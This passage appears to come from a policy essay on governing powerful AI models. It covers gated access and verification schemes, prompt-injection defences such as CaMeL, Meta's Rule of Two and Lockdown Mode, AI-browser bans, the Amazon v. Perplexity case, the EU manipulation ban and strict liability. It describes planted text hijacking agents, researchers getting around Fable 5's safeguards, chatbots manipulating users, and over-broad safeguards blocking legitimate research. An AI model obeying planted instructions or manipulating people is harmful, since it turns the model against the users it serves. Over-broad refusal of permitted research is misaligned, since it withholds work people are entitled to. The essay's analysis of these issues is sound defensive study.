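Biology has followed a similar but more cautious course. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how closely medical research can resemble harmful work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests and let Fable 5 answer questions about symptoms and lab results.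 Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers could not rely on Fable 5. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program now gives vetted professionals more permissive biology safeguards on the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Each exemption covers only its own field, so a verified penetration tester still has the same biology safeguards as before.

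### What each kind of gate assumes

The current schemes combine three ways of gating, and each can fail for its own reasons.

Limiting access by user assumes that a person's credentials predict what that person will do, and that the person at the keyboard is the one who passed the check. But an employee may turn dishonest, or a thief may steal a login. To protect accounts from theft, Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to use company-controlled devices and sign-in methods that resist phishing, and OpenAI withdraws access from individuals who no longer have a qualifying security key on their account. These measures reveal little about the account owner's intentions, so the companies also depend on monitoring what verified users do.

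Screening requests works only if the danger is visible in what the user asks. Often it is, but someone can divide a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Screening also depends on the fallback model being weak enough to be safe, which becomes less certain with each new generation. By August, blocked biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

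Gating by time assumes that others will soon have the same ability and that defenders can use the interval well. Anthropic's scale for grading failures of its safeguards gives the hypothetical case of a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The discovery would have helped an attacker greatly before anyone knew of the flaw in December 2021, but it would not help today because every scanner detects it. Time helps only if defenders use it to make repairs and the people who run the software install them. A head start probably helps less in biology, since human immune systems can't be updated as quickly as software.

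### Who decides, and who has to wait

These schemes give private companies a power like licensing. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity verification or explain the checks behind it. A doctor who loses a licence can normally demand reasons and appeal to someone outside the licensing body, but a security researcher whom both companies reject can only reapply or use weaker tools.

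The companies also have a commercial interest in where they set the limits. Besides cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5's safeguards cover attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system and work on building advanced language models. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. That reason may be sincere, but restricting these uses also hinders competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive matters.

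Defenders of gating can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access, and that only the company running the model can act immediately. The process also relies partly on outside judgement, since Anthropic accepts accreditation from established industry bodies as evidence and reviews its top tier with the US government.

Government involvement has its own drawbacks. In June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, away from both models. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time and so suspended access for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls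 four days later. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept serving American users, but everyone else would still have lost access. Anthropic now calls for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers and for a durable, transparent process. This would answer the objection better than a company's discretion or an emergency order.

A related complaint is that gating favours the defenders who least need the capability. Large technology companies already employ skilled security teams, while a town's water utility faces the same criminals and may have nobody who could complete the application. An established testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with a single recognised accreditation, but a smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with specialist certificates and recent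 evidence of client work. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but together they favour firms that already have a track record. Poorer countries have fewer such firms, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Anthropic's answer is to share the model's results without giving users direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a suggested repair. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a service that returns a list of flaws and proposed fixes but does not let them instruct the model. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use, and it has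 promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

This is the best reply to the complaint because it lets people benefit without giving them the dangerous access. When someone repairs a flaw in shared software, every user who installs the update gets the repair. The arrangement does less for software that only one place uses. A tax system written for a single small country gains nothing from 40 companies checking their own products, so its maintainers must still find the money and staff to check it themselves.

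### Privacy and blocked work

Verification requires people to give up information that many would rather keep private. An individual applicant to Anthropic has to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Some security researchers publish under pseudonyms to avoid retaliation from criminals or governments, and they have the most to lose if someone steals the records. People who never applied were affected too, because the 30-day retention rule covered all traffic on Fable 5 at its launch, including that of business customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that little now separates safety monitoring from possible government access to the data.

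Anthropic replies that it does not train models on this data, logs every instance of human access, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also developing a way for eligible organisations to store the records on cloud systems they control. These protections are real, but customers have to take most of them on trust. Restricting access by user or by pattern of requests involves some loss of privacy, because a company has to know something about its customers to judge which ones are trustworthy.

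Blocking requests does more visible damage. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) was using Claude to analyse a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Anthropic's coding tool. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis and directed the writer to the verification programme. When Fable 5 came out, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

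Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were overly broad. It says that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, and that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved no fallback. But the blocks affect users unevenly. A novelist might never meet one, while a virologist would meet one in almost every session. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension also increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding. Still, the August biology update and the new rule for source code show that a developer can narrow its safeguards after launch, and it's far easier to loosen a hosted model's limits later than to recall a model that people have downloaded.

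### Work on the consequences instead

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) doubts that policy should rely on controlling access at all. He considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and expects a continuing arms race between those who build them and those who defeat them. Sophisticated users can also turn to open-weight models, which are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes and which nobody can restrict access to. He concludes that preventing misuse by such users is impractical and that managing the risk requires focusing on its downstream effects. Against disinformation, for example, he suggests giving honest publishers better ways to prove where their material comes from. In computer security, the same approach would mean repairing software faster and limiting how far an intruder can get.

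Supporters of gating can accept much of this. Project Glasswing was partly a downstream measure, since it restricted access to allow time to repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Rescorla's claim is about sophisticated users, and a gate that an expert can avoid may still stop a less skilled attacker or force them to use a weaker model.

The disagreement matters most where society has little protection against the consequences. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, and a company can restore its files from a backup. After a biological attack, the remaining measures are to detect the outbreak and treat the sick, and people will already have died. Even a modestly effective restriction on access may be worth the false alarms when the risk is of this kind. For ordinary software flaws, the restriction is meant to allow time for repairs, and keeping it after they are done mainly wastes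 honest users' time.

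## The case for restricting what the system may do and where

A deployment restriction applies no matter what the model has read, so it can help where identity checks cannot, such as when the model reads a hostile web page. People who favour these restrictions assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, and they want ordinary software with fixed rules to limit what it can do when that happens.

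If even that leaves too much risk, David C advises that the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). A bank that took his advice might let a model explain a transfer to a customer but never connect it to the software that moves the money. Fixed limits can also expose an attack in progress. He expects attackers to need several tries to get an attack right, and each failed attempt to use a tool can alert a security team that keeps good records.

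Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action that could do damage. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents that can do less.

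### Whose privileges apply

The simplest rule is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule came out of a discussion on X between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The surrounding software has to record who wrote each piece of text and, before each action, check what that writer may do. For example, an assistant reading a colleague's message could open a folder that the colleague shares, but not the user's other files.

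Real conversations mix text from many people, so the safe policy is to apply the privileges of the least trusted writer. If one of fifty messages were a stranger's email, the assistant would lose access to the user's files until it started over. The rule also depends on knowing whom the agent is acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

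Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have any two of these within a session. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise, for instance by approving actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta reasons that the worst attacks need all three. The attacker has to get text into the agent, use it to reach something valuable, and then make the agent send that out or act on it, so removing any one step stops the attack.

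### An email assistant with one power removed

The table shows what happens to four ordinary tasks when an assistant's owner takes away one of its three powers: reading strangers' messages, seeing the user's files and old mail, and sending mail.

| Task | No strangers' messages | No files or old mail | No sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a new message from an unknown sender | Lost | Kept | Kept |
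| Report a project's status from colleagues' emails | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Tell regular collaborators about a holiday | Kept | Lost, unless the user lists them | Draft only |
| Answer a new customer from a contract on file | Lost | Lost | Draft only |

An assistant that cannot read strangers' messages can work only among people the user already trusts. That may suit an engineer who deals with one team, but a sales office would lose most of the benefit. If the assistant is instead denied access to files and old mail, it can still summarise and translate, but it has no background information about the user's affairs. Even then, it may handle some private data, because a stranger's message can itself be confidential, as when a patient writes to a clinic.

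Preventing the assistant from sending messages sacrifices the least usefulness, since it can still read and draft, and the user only has to check and send each draft. This is a small burden for one person. But if a company's assistant answers 10,000 customers a day and each draft takes 20 seconds to check, the checking takes about 56 hours a day, or seven full-time employees. That removes much of the reason for automating the work.

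Checking is also imperfect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a message is much harder to review by voice than on a screen, and that even a vigilant user may miss information concealed in a draft. Meta would also let the assistant email trusted recipients unsupervised. This restriction keeps private data from leaving the organisation, but a misled assistant could still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

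Meta doesn't present its rule as complete. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false statements in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, especially agents that work in the background with nobody there to approve their actions.

A sandbox can apply similar limits to an agent that writes and runs code. The owner lists the few outside addresses that the code may contact, such as a site with programming documentation. Any other connection fails, whatever code the model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox does not make their example agent, which analyses company databases, any less useful. Private data could still leave through the answers and charts the agent is supposed to produce.

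### CaMeL plans first and reads later

An agent can keep all three powers more safely if outside text cannot choose its actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL on this idea and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder and says that Bob's address is in the last email.

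CaMeL uses two language models, one privileged and one quarantined. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools and can only return an address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it carries the email's untrusted tag. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user has already approved the address, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

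The email cannot add a step to the program because the privileged model finishes writing it before either model reads the email. A hostile email could still change the address, so CaMeL also needs tags and policies. They act as the kind of external policy engine that Pant and colleagues excluded from their theorem, and they work even if the quarantined model is completely fooled.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the content an agent handles is true. If a user has an agent send today's schedule to the boss, a planted calendar entry cannot redirect the message, but it can falsify the schedule. CaMeL's protection also depends on someone writing sensible policies and on the interpreter applying them correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could leak private information.

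### What the guarantee costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Seven points would be a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, but later researchers who ran CaMeL themselves found a much larger loss.

| Tasks, and who ran them | CaMeL | Newer design | Same type of agent without policy checks |
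|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 AgentDojo tasks, *SecureClaw* | 30% | SecureClaw, 61% | Not given |
| Banking tasks, Garby and colleagues | 37.5% | Randori, 65–75% | CaMeL, 67–71% |
| Messaging tasks, TypeGuard's developers | 33% | TypeGuard, 38% | TypeGuard, 71% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) recorded no successful attack on CaMeL in 629 attempts. The reruns don't prove the original figure wrong, because they used different models and sometimes adapted code, and the banking test has only 16 tasks. But they consistently show that strict policies can make an agent much less useful.

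Garby and colleagues also tested CaMeL with its policies switched off. It still planned before reading, and it let through only 5 of 622 completed attack runs. Switching the policies on stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. Planning first was normally enough because, for two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never have been in the plan for the user's task.

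For an agent that can move money, a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks is a weak reason to give up the policies. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker looks for the remaining 1%. Such a benchmark shows little about how quickly someone would find it.

Newer systems try to recover the lost tasks. Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, tests its program in a simulated environment before running it on real data. While writing the program, it can also decide in advance to trust specific outside data. Of 1,296 runs under attack, the attack succeeded in only 2. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the file was false. Software that tracks where data came from can prevent this only by refusing the task, because the user has asked the agent to act on an untrusted document.

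*Kairos* (2026) enforces security at the boundary where an agent's actions take effect, and can hold back one action while the rest of the task continues. With one model, it completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% with no defence. The drop was larger on open-ended tasks under attack, from 55.5% to 37.1%. CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's design but checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and ask the model to repair it.

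Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. Sending an email has a clear meaning that a policy can refer to, but a click may log someone in or delete a file, depending on what is under the cursor. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner prepares in advance for the possible screens, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive screen could still steer it into the wrong branch.

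The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that text which one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. They therefore gave agents separate channels for instructions and data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

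### Lockdown Mode

Few people will build a system like CaMeL themselves, but they can turn on a built-in setting. In February 2026 OpenAI gave organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans an optional setting that removes many of ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company began extending it to personal accounts and small-business plans on 4 June. The announcement also introduced warning labels for riskier features.

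Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research (including shopping research), Agent Mode, file downloads, live connections to other services, and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's writing and coding workspace. The user can still browse saved copies of web pages, which OpenAI serves from its own network. Because no live request leaves that network, an attacker can't use browsing to send private data out.

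In Meta's terms, the setting mainly removes ChatGPT's ability to communicate. ChatGPT can still give a wrong answer after reading hostile text in a saved page. But a lawyer discussing a confidential merger with ChatGPT is probably more worried about a leak than a bad summary, so the tradeoff is reasonable.

Lockdown Mode helps only if somebody turns it on. OpenAI says most users do not need it and aims it at people such as executives and security teams. A user who turns it on for a sensitive document has to turn it off to book a flight, and may forget to turn it back on. Administrators can also keep selected apps available because some essential work depends on them, but each exception may reopen a route for data to leak out.

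Asking users for permission more often can't easily replace restrictions on the system. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL can tire its users, and Willison fears that people who receive constant requests will approve everything. A restriction that applies by default and rarely requires approval is more likely to remain effective when users are busy than one that depends on their patience.

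### Employers and governments

An employer can make the choice for its staff. In December 2025, analysts at the advisory firm Gartner told companies that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that their reasons included prompt injection, stolen logins and mistaken purchases. They also worried that employees would have the browser complete their cybersecurity training.

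Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban on AI browsers futile because the technology is already everywhere inside companies. Some employees would probably evade a ban for that reason, but a company can still control the computers it owns. The greater danger is that employees move the work to personal devices, where the company can neither limit the agent nor see what it does. An approved alternative would make this less tempting. Meta's example research agent runs in a sandboxed browser with no saved logins, so staff could search the web without exposing the company's accounts.

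China's government faced the same problem on a larger scale in March 2026, when people across the country began trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had been warned not to install it on office devices. Several had to report existing copies to their superiors so that security staff could check and perhaps remove them. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that the ban also covered some employees' personal phones on the company network.

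Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) described nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for engineers to install OpenClaw on their laptops, and local governments offering grants to start-ups that built on it. The queue is evidence of strong demand for the agent, but not of bank employees breaking the rule. A ban limited to state offices and banks is easier to defend than one covering everybody, since a hijacked agent in those workplaces could reach other people's money and records.

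### May a website shut agents out?

Website owners may also want to restrict agents, and users may disagree with them. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account at the customer's request. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon.com. If the assistant had identified itself as an agent, Amazon could have blocked it, but the assistant did not. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop.

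The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity directs it. Smith replied that the federal law concerns access by a person, and that the user gains access, using the assistant as a tool. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as legally and technically correct.

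On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August ruling sent the case back to the district court without finally deciding it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Amazon may still have claims under its terms of service. An agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, might also fall under the anti-hacking laws.

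Both sides have commercial interests. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so excluding a competitor's agent could help its business as well as protect its customers. The court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and thought an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". Still, a website has a legitimate reason to know when an agent is using an account. It could then ask the account holder to confirm a large purchase. This is a milder restriction than a ban, but it works only if agents identify themselves as agents.

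### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts AI by what it does to people. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator need not show that the company intended this result, because the ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those built for it.

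A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where the distorted behaviour causes or is likely to cause significant harm. National authorities enforce both bans. The maximum fine, available since August 2025, is €35 million or, for larger companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The conditions narrow the ban considerably. A sales chatbot that invents a deadline to sell someone an overpriced kettle is deceptive, but the harm is too small for the ban to apply. If it uses the same trick to get a pensioner to put her savings into a worthless fund, Article 5 could well apply. If a chatbot honestly presents a risky investment and the customer loses money, the harm may be serious, but the ban doesn't apply because the chatbot didn't manipulate the customer.

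The ban is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the same model may help one user stop smoking and pressure another into a loan, and its developer sells it for neither purpose. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said that the prohibitions can cover general-purpose systems and that providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A regulator would still need to show how the system affected people's decisions, which may require records of private conversations and some idea of what the users would otherwise have done.

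Technical restrictions are also weaker against chatbots that persuade people. Software can check the recipient before an email assistant sends a message, but a chatbot needs only words to persuade. Restricting where it operates is more practical. A regulator could, for example, bar chatbots from selling high-interest loans and enforce that rule without proving that any particular conversation was manipulative. The rule would also exclude honest chatbots from that market.

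## The case for holding developers liable without a defect

Restrictions prevent some harm, and somebody has to bear the cost of the rest. Suppose a man has an AI agent buy his groceries. Someone plants text on a shop's page that makes the agent ignore his nut allergy, and he ends up in hospital. The attacker has disappeared. The developer had warned its customers about such attacks and used every safeguard known at the time that would still let the agent shop.

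In most of the United States, the man would probably get nothing from the developer. An injured customer can usually make a manufacturer pay only by showing that the product had a defect, but this agent's hazard was inherent. American lawyers call parts of product liability "strict" because even a careful manufacturer may have to pay, but the customer must still prove the defect. Some scholars and legislators want to drop that requirement for advanced AI, so that developers pay for the harm their systems do even if nobody could have built them better.

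### Three kinds of defect

Product liability is mainly state law, but courts often draw on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, sets out the rules as it understands them. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was.
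- A design defect exists if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists if the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings.

The first kind hardly applies to the grocery agent, because every customer had the same model and it worked as built. A warning claim would fail if the developer's warning was adequate. That leaves a design claim, for which the man would normally have to show that a safer version was feasible at reasonable cost when he got the product. The court would weigh the reduction in risk against the extra cost and any loss of usefulness.

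Some states also apply an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test might help a man who had never heard of prompt injection, though less so as the danger becomes common knowledge. If the agent had sent his savings to a thief, he would face another obstacle, because product liability mainly covers injury and property damage. American courts leave most purely financial losses to contract law, so his claim would probably depend on terms the developer wrote.

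### A new safeguard can create a defect

For decades, injured fingers seemed to be an inherent hazard of table saws, because a blade that cuts wood also cuts flesh. Then an inventor developed a device that stops the blade almost instantly when it touches flesh. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a $1.5 million award to a worker who had injured his hand on a saw that lacked such a device. The manufacturer objected that the device would make its low-priced saw heavier and much more expensive, but the court left that tradeoff to the jury.

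A company also cannot rely on its competitors being equally slow. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may lag in adopting a useful device.

Now suppose another company shows that a small program outside the model can compare each purchase with the customer's list of allergens. The program costs little and blocks almost no legitimate orders. A developer that leaves it out is selling an agent with a design defect, even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

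Most safeguards for agents involve a harder tradeoff. A claimant could point to CaMeL, which plans before it reads, and the developer could reply that its strict policies prevent too many ordinary tasks. A jury might accept this reply for an agent that summarises the news and reject it for one that runs medical equipment. The answer could also change quickly because the developer of a hosted model, unlike the maker of a saw that has left the factory, can change its product for every customer overnight. A claimant can therefore argue that the developer should have added a new safeguard as soon as one was available.

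This definition of a defect gives a developer a financial reason not to look very hard for a workable safeguard, because it does not pay for the harm as long as nobody has found one. A developer that had to pay in any case would save money by finding one.

### Products that nobody can make safe

In 1965, section 402A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* made sellers liable for defective products that were unreasonably dangerous, but comment k to that section made an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example was the Pasteur treatment for rabies, a vaccine that sometimes caused serious injury. The comment treats selling the vaccine as fully justified because untreated rabies leads to a dreadful death. An unavoidably unsafe product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. This rule suits a patient who chooses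 the vaccine over rabies, but it doesn't suit a hospital that criminals attack with the help of a coding model, because the hospital did not choose the risk.

Ohio's exemption for dangers that nobody can remove without spoiling the product applies only if ordinary people recognise the danger. That second condition may matter for AI, because most people know that a knife cuts, but far fewer know that an AI browser can follow instructions on a web page.

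A court could also decide that a product is too dangerous to sell at all, even if no safer version exists. The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed this in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983). A young man had dived into an above-ground pool about three and a half feet deep. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. The court held that a jury could find that the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness, even if there was no other way to make the bottom.

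Few courts have followed this decision. In 1987 New Jersey's legislature limited the idea to products that are extremely dangerous and have little or no use, among other conditions. The 1998 Restatement does not impose liability for whole categories of common products such as alcohol, guns and above-ground pools, but it leaves open liability for a "manifestly unreasonable" design such as an exploding novelty cigar. A general assistant is far too useful to count as such a design, though a chatbot built only to pressure lonely people into taking loans might qualify.

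### Making the developer pay anyway

The usual argument for strict liability starts with who profits. The developer of the grocery agent earns money from millions of successful orders and can spread the cost of a rare injury over all of them, which the man in hospital can't do. The developer also sees the attack records and can run experiments on the model, while the injured man would have to hire experts to propose a better design for a system they may not be allowed to inspect.

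Strict liability also affects how much of a dangerous activity a company does. Suppose a new feature would earn its developer $3 million a year and, even with every reasonable precaution, cause $5 million of harm to other people. Under a negligence rule, which makes only careless parties pay, the developer takes the precautions, owes nothing and launches. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $2 million a year, so it would hold the feature back or restrict it until the harm fell below $3 million. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts applying negligence look at how carefully someone carried out an activity and seldom ask whether they should have done less of it.

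American law already imposes liability without fault for some activities. A company that demolishes a building with explosives must pay for the damage it causes to neighbours even if it did everything right. Under the Restatement's current test, an activity is "abnormally dangerous" if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

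The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should put the training and deployment of advanced AI in this class. He doubts that negligence law is enough, because a claimant has to name a specific precaution that the developer unreasonably failed to take. When nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, even though a cautious developer could have waited to train or deploy it.

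An inherent hazard fits the first half of the test well if the risk is physical and large enough. The second half, which requires that the activity not be common, is harder to meet. The Restatement's commentary treats electric lines as common because they run through every neighbourhood, even if only one company owns them. By the same reasoning, AI could count as common because more than a billion people use it, even though only a few companies train the most advanced models. Weil's proposal is therefore more plausible for a new and unusually dangerous model than for an everyday chatbot.

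Weil also wants to deter disasters so large that no company could pay for them, or that would leave no court to order payment. He would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk. Suppose a certain kind of failure usually costs $1 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss that victims could never collect is

$100,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $10,000,000

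for each failure. Adding that sum to the ordinary $1 million would make the developer take the larger danger into account before it happened. A court would have trouble estimating the probability, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Courts also normally reserve them for conduct much worse than an unlucky accident, so legislation would probably have to come first.

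### Lost benefits and other people's crimes

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks strict liability could make society worse off. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes his objection that courts would see the injuries AI causes but not its less visible benefits, and so would discourage systems that do far more good than harm. Suppose the feature in the example above also gave the public $4 million of benefits that the developer could not charge for. The total benefit would be $7 million and the harm $5 million, but a developer facing strict liability would still cancel the feature.

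This is a real drawback, but only if the developer cannot raise its price. If customers will pay more, strict liability passes the cost of the harm on to the people who benefit from the model. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer that gives a model away has no later sales from which to recover the cost.

Proving causation is harder still. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still prove that the AI system caused the harm. If an agent deletes a company's files, its records may show each step from the planted text to the deletion. But when someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the conversations may have contributed a lot, a little or not at all, alongside illness, family and school.

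Often a person also chose to cause the harm. Victims of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their relatives have sued OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. In one of these cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Making developers pay for every crime involving their models would be like making a telephone company pay for every fraud committed by phone.

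A narrower rule avoids some of these problems. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, unless the user intended or could have foreseen it. Strict liability makes the most sense in cases like this, where an agent's own action injures a bystander and the agent's records show how it happened.

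### The American vaccine fund

The United States has run a no-fault scheme for one unavoidable hazard, injuries from vaccines, since 1988. In the early 1980s, parents filed many lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress feared shortages and passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, which created the scheme.

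Under the Act, an injured person files a claim against the government, and a specialist judge decides it. A table lists recognised injuries and the period in which each must appear, for instance a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Claimants with other injuries must prove causation, but no claimant has to show a defect. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually also pays the lawyer's fees, even if a reasonable claim fails.

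The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The fund has paid more than $5 billion, and in recent decades has compensated roughly one person for every million doses distributed.

A similar levy on browsing agents might be very small. Yearly losses of $3.65 million, spread over the 10 million daily sessions in the earlier example, would come to a tenth of a cent each. If attackers became a hundred times more active, the levy would rise to 10 cents per session.

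The table would be harder to copy. Doctors know what a severe allergic reaction looks like and how soon it follows an injection. A fund could similarly use an agent's records to recognise that it had been hijacked, but it could not specify how soon after a conversation a harmful change of mind should appear.

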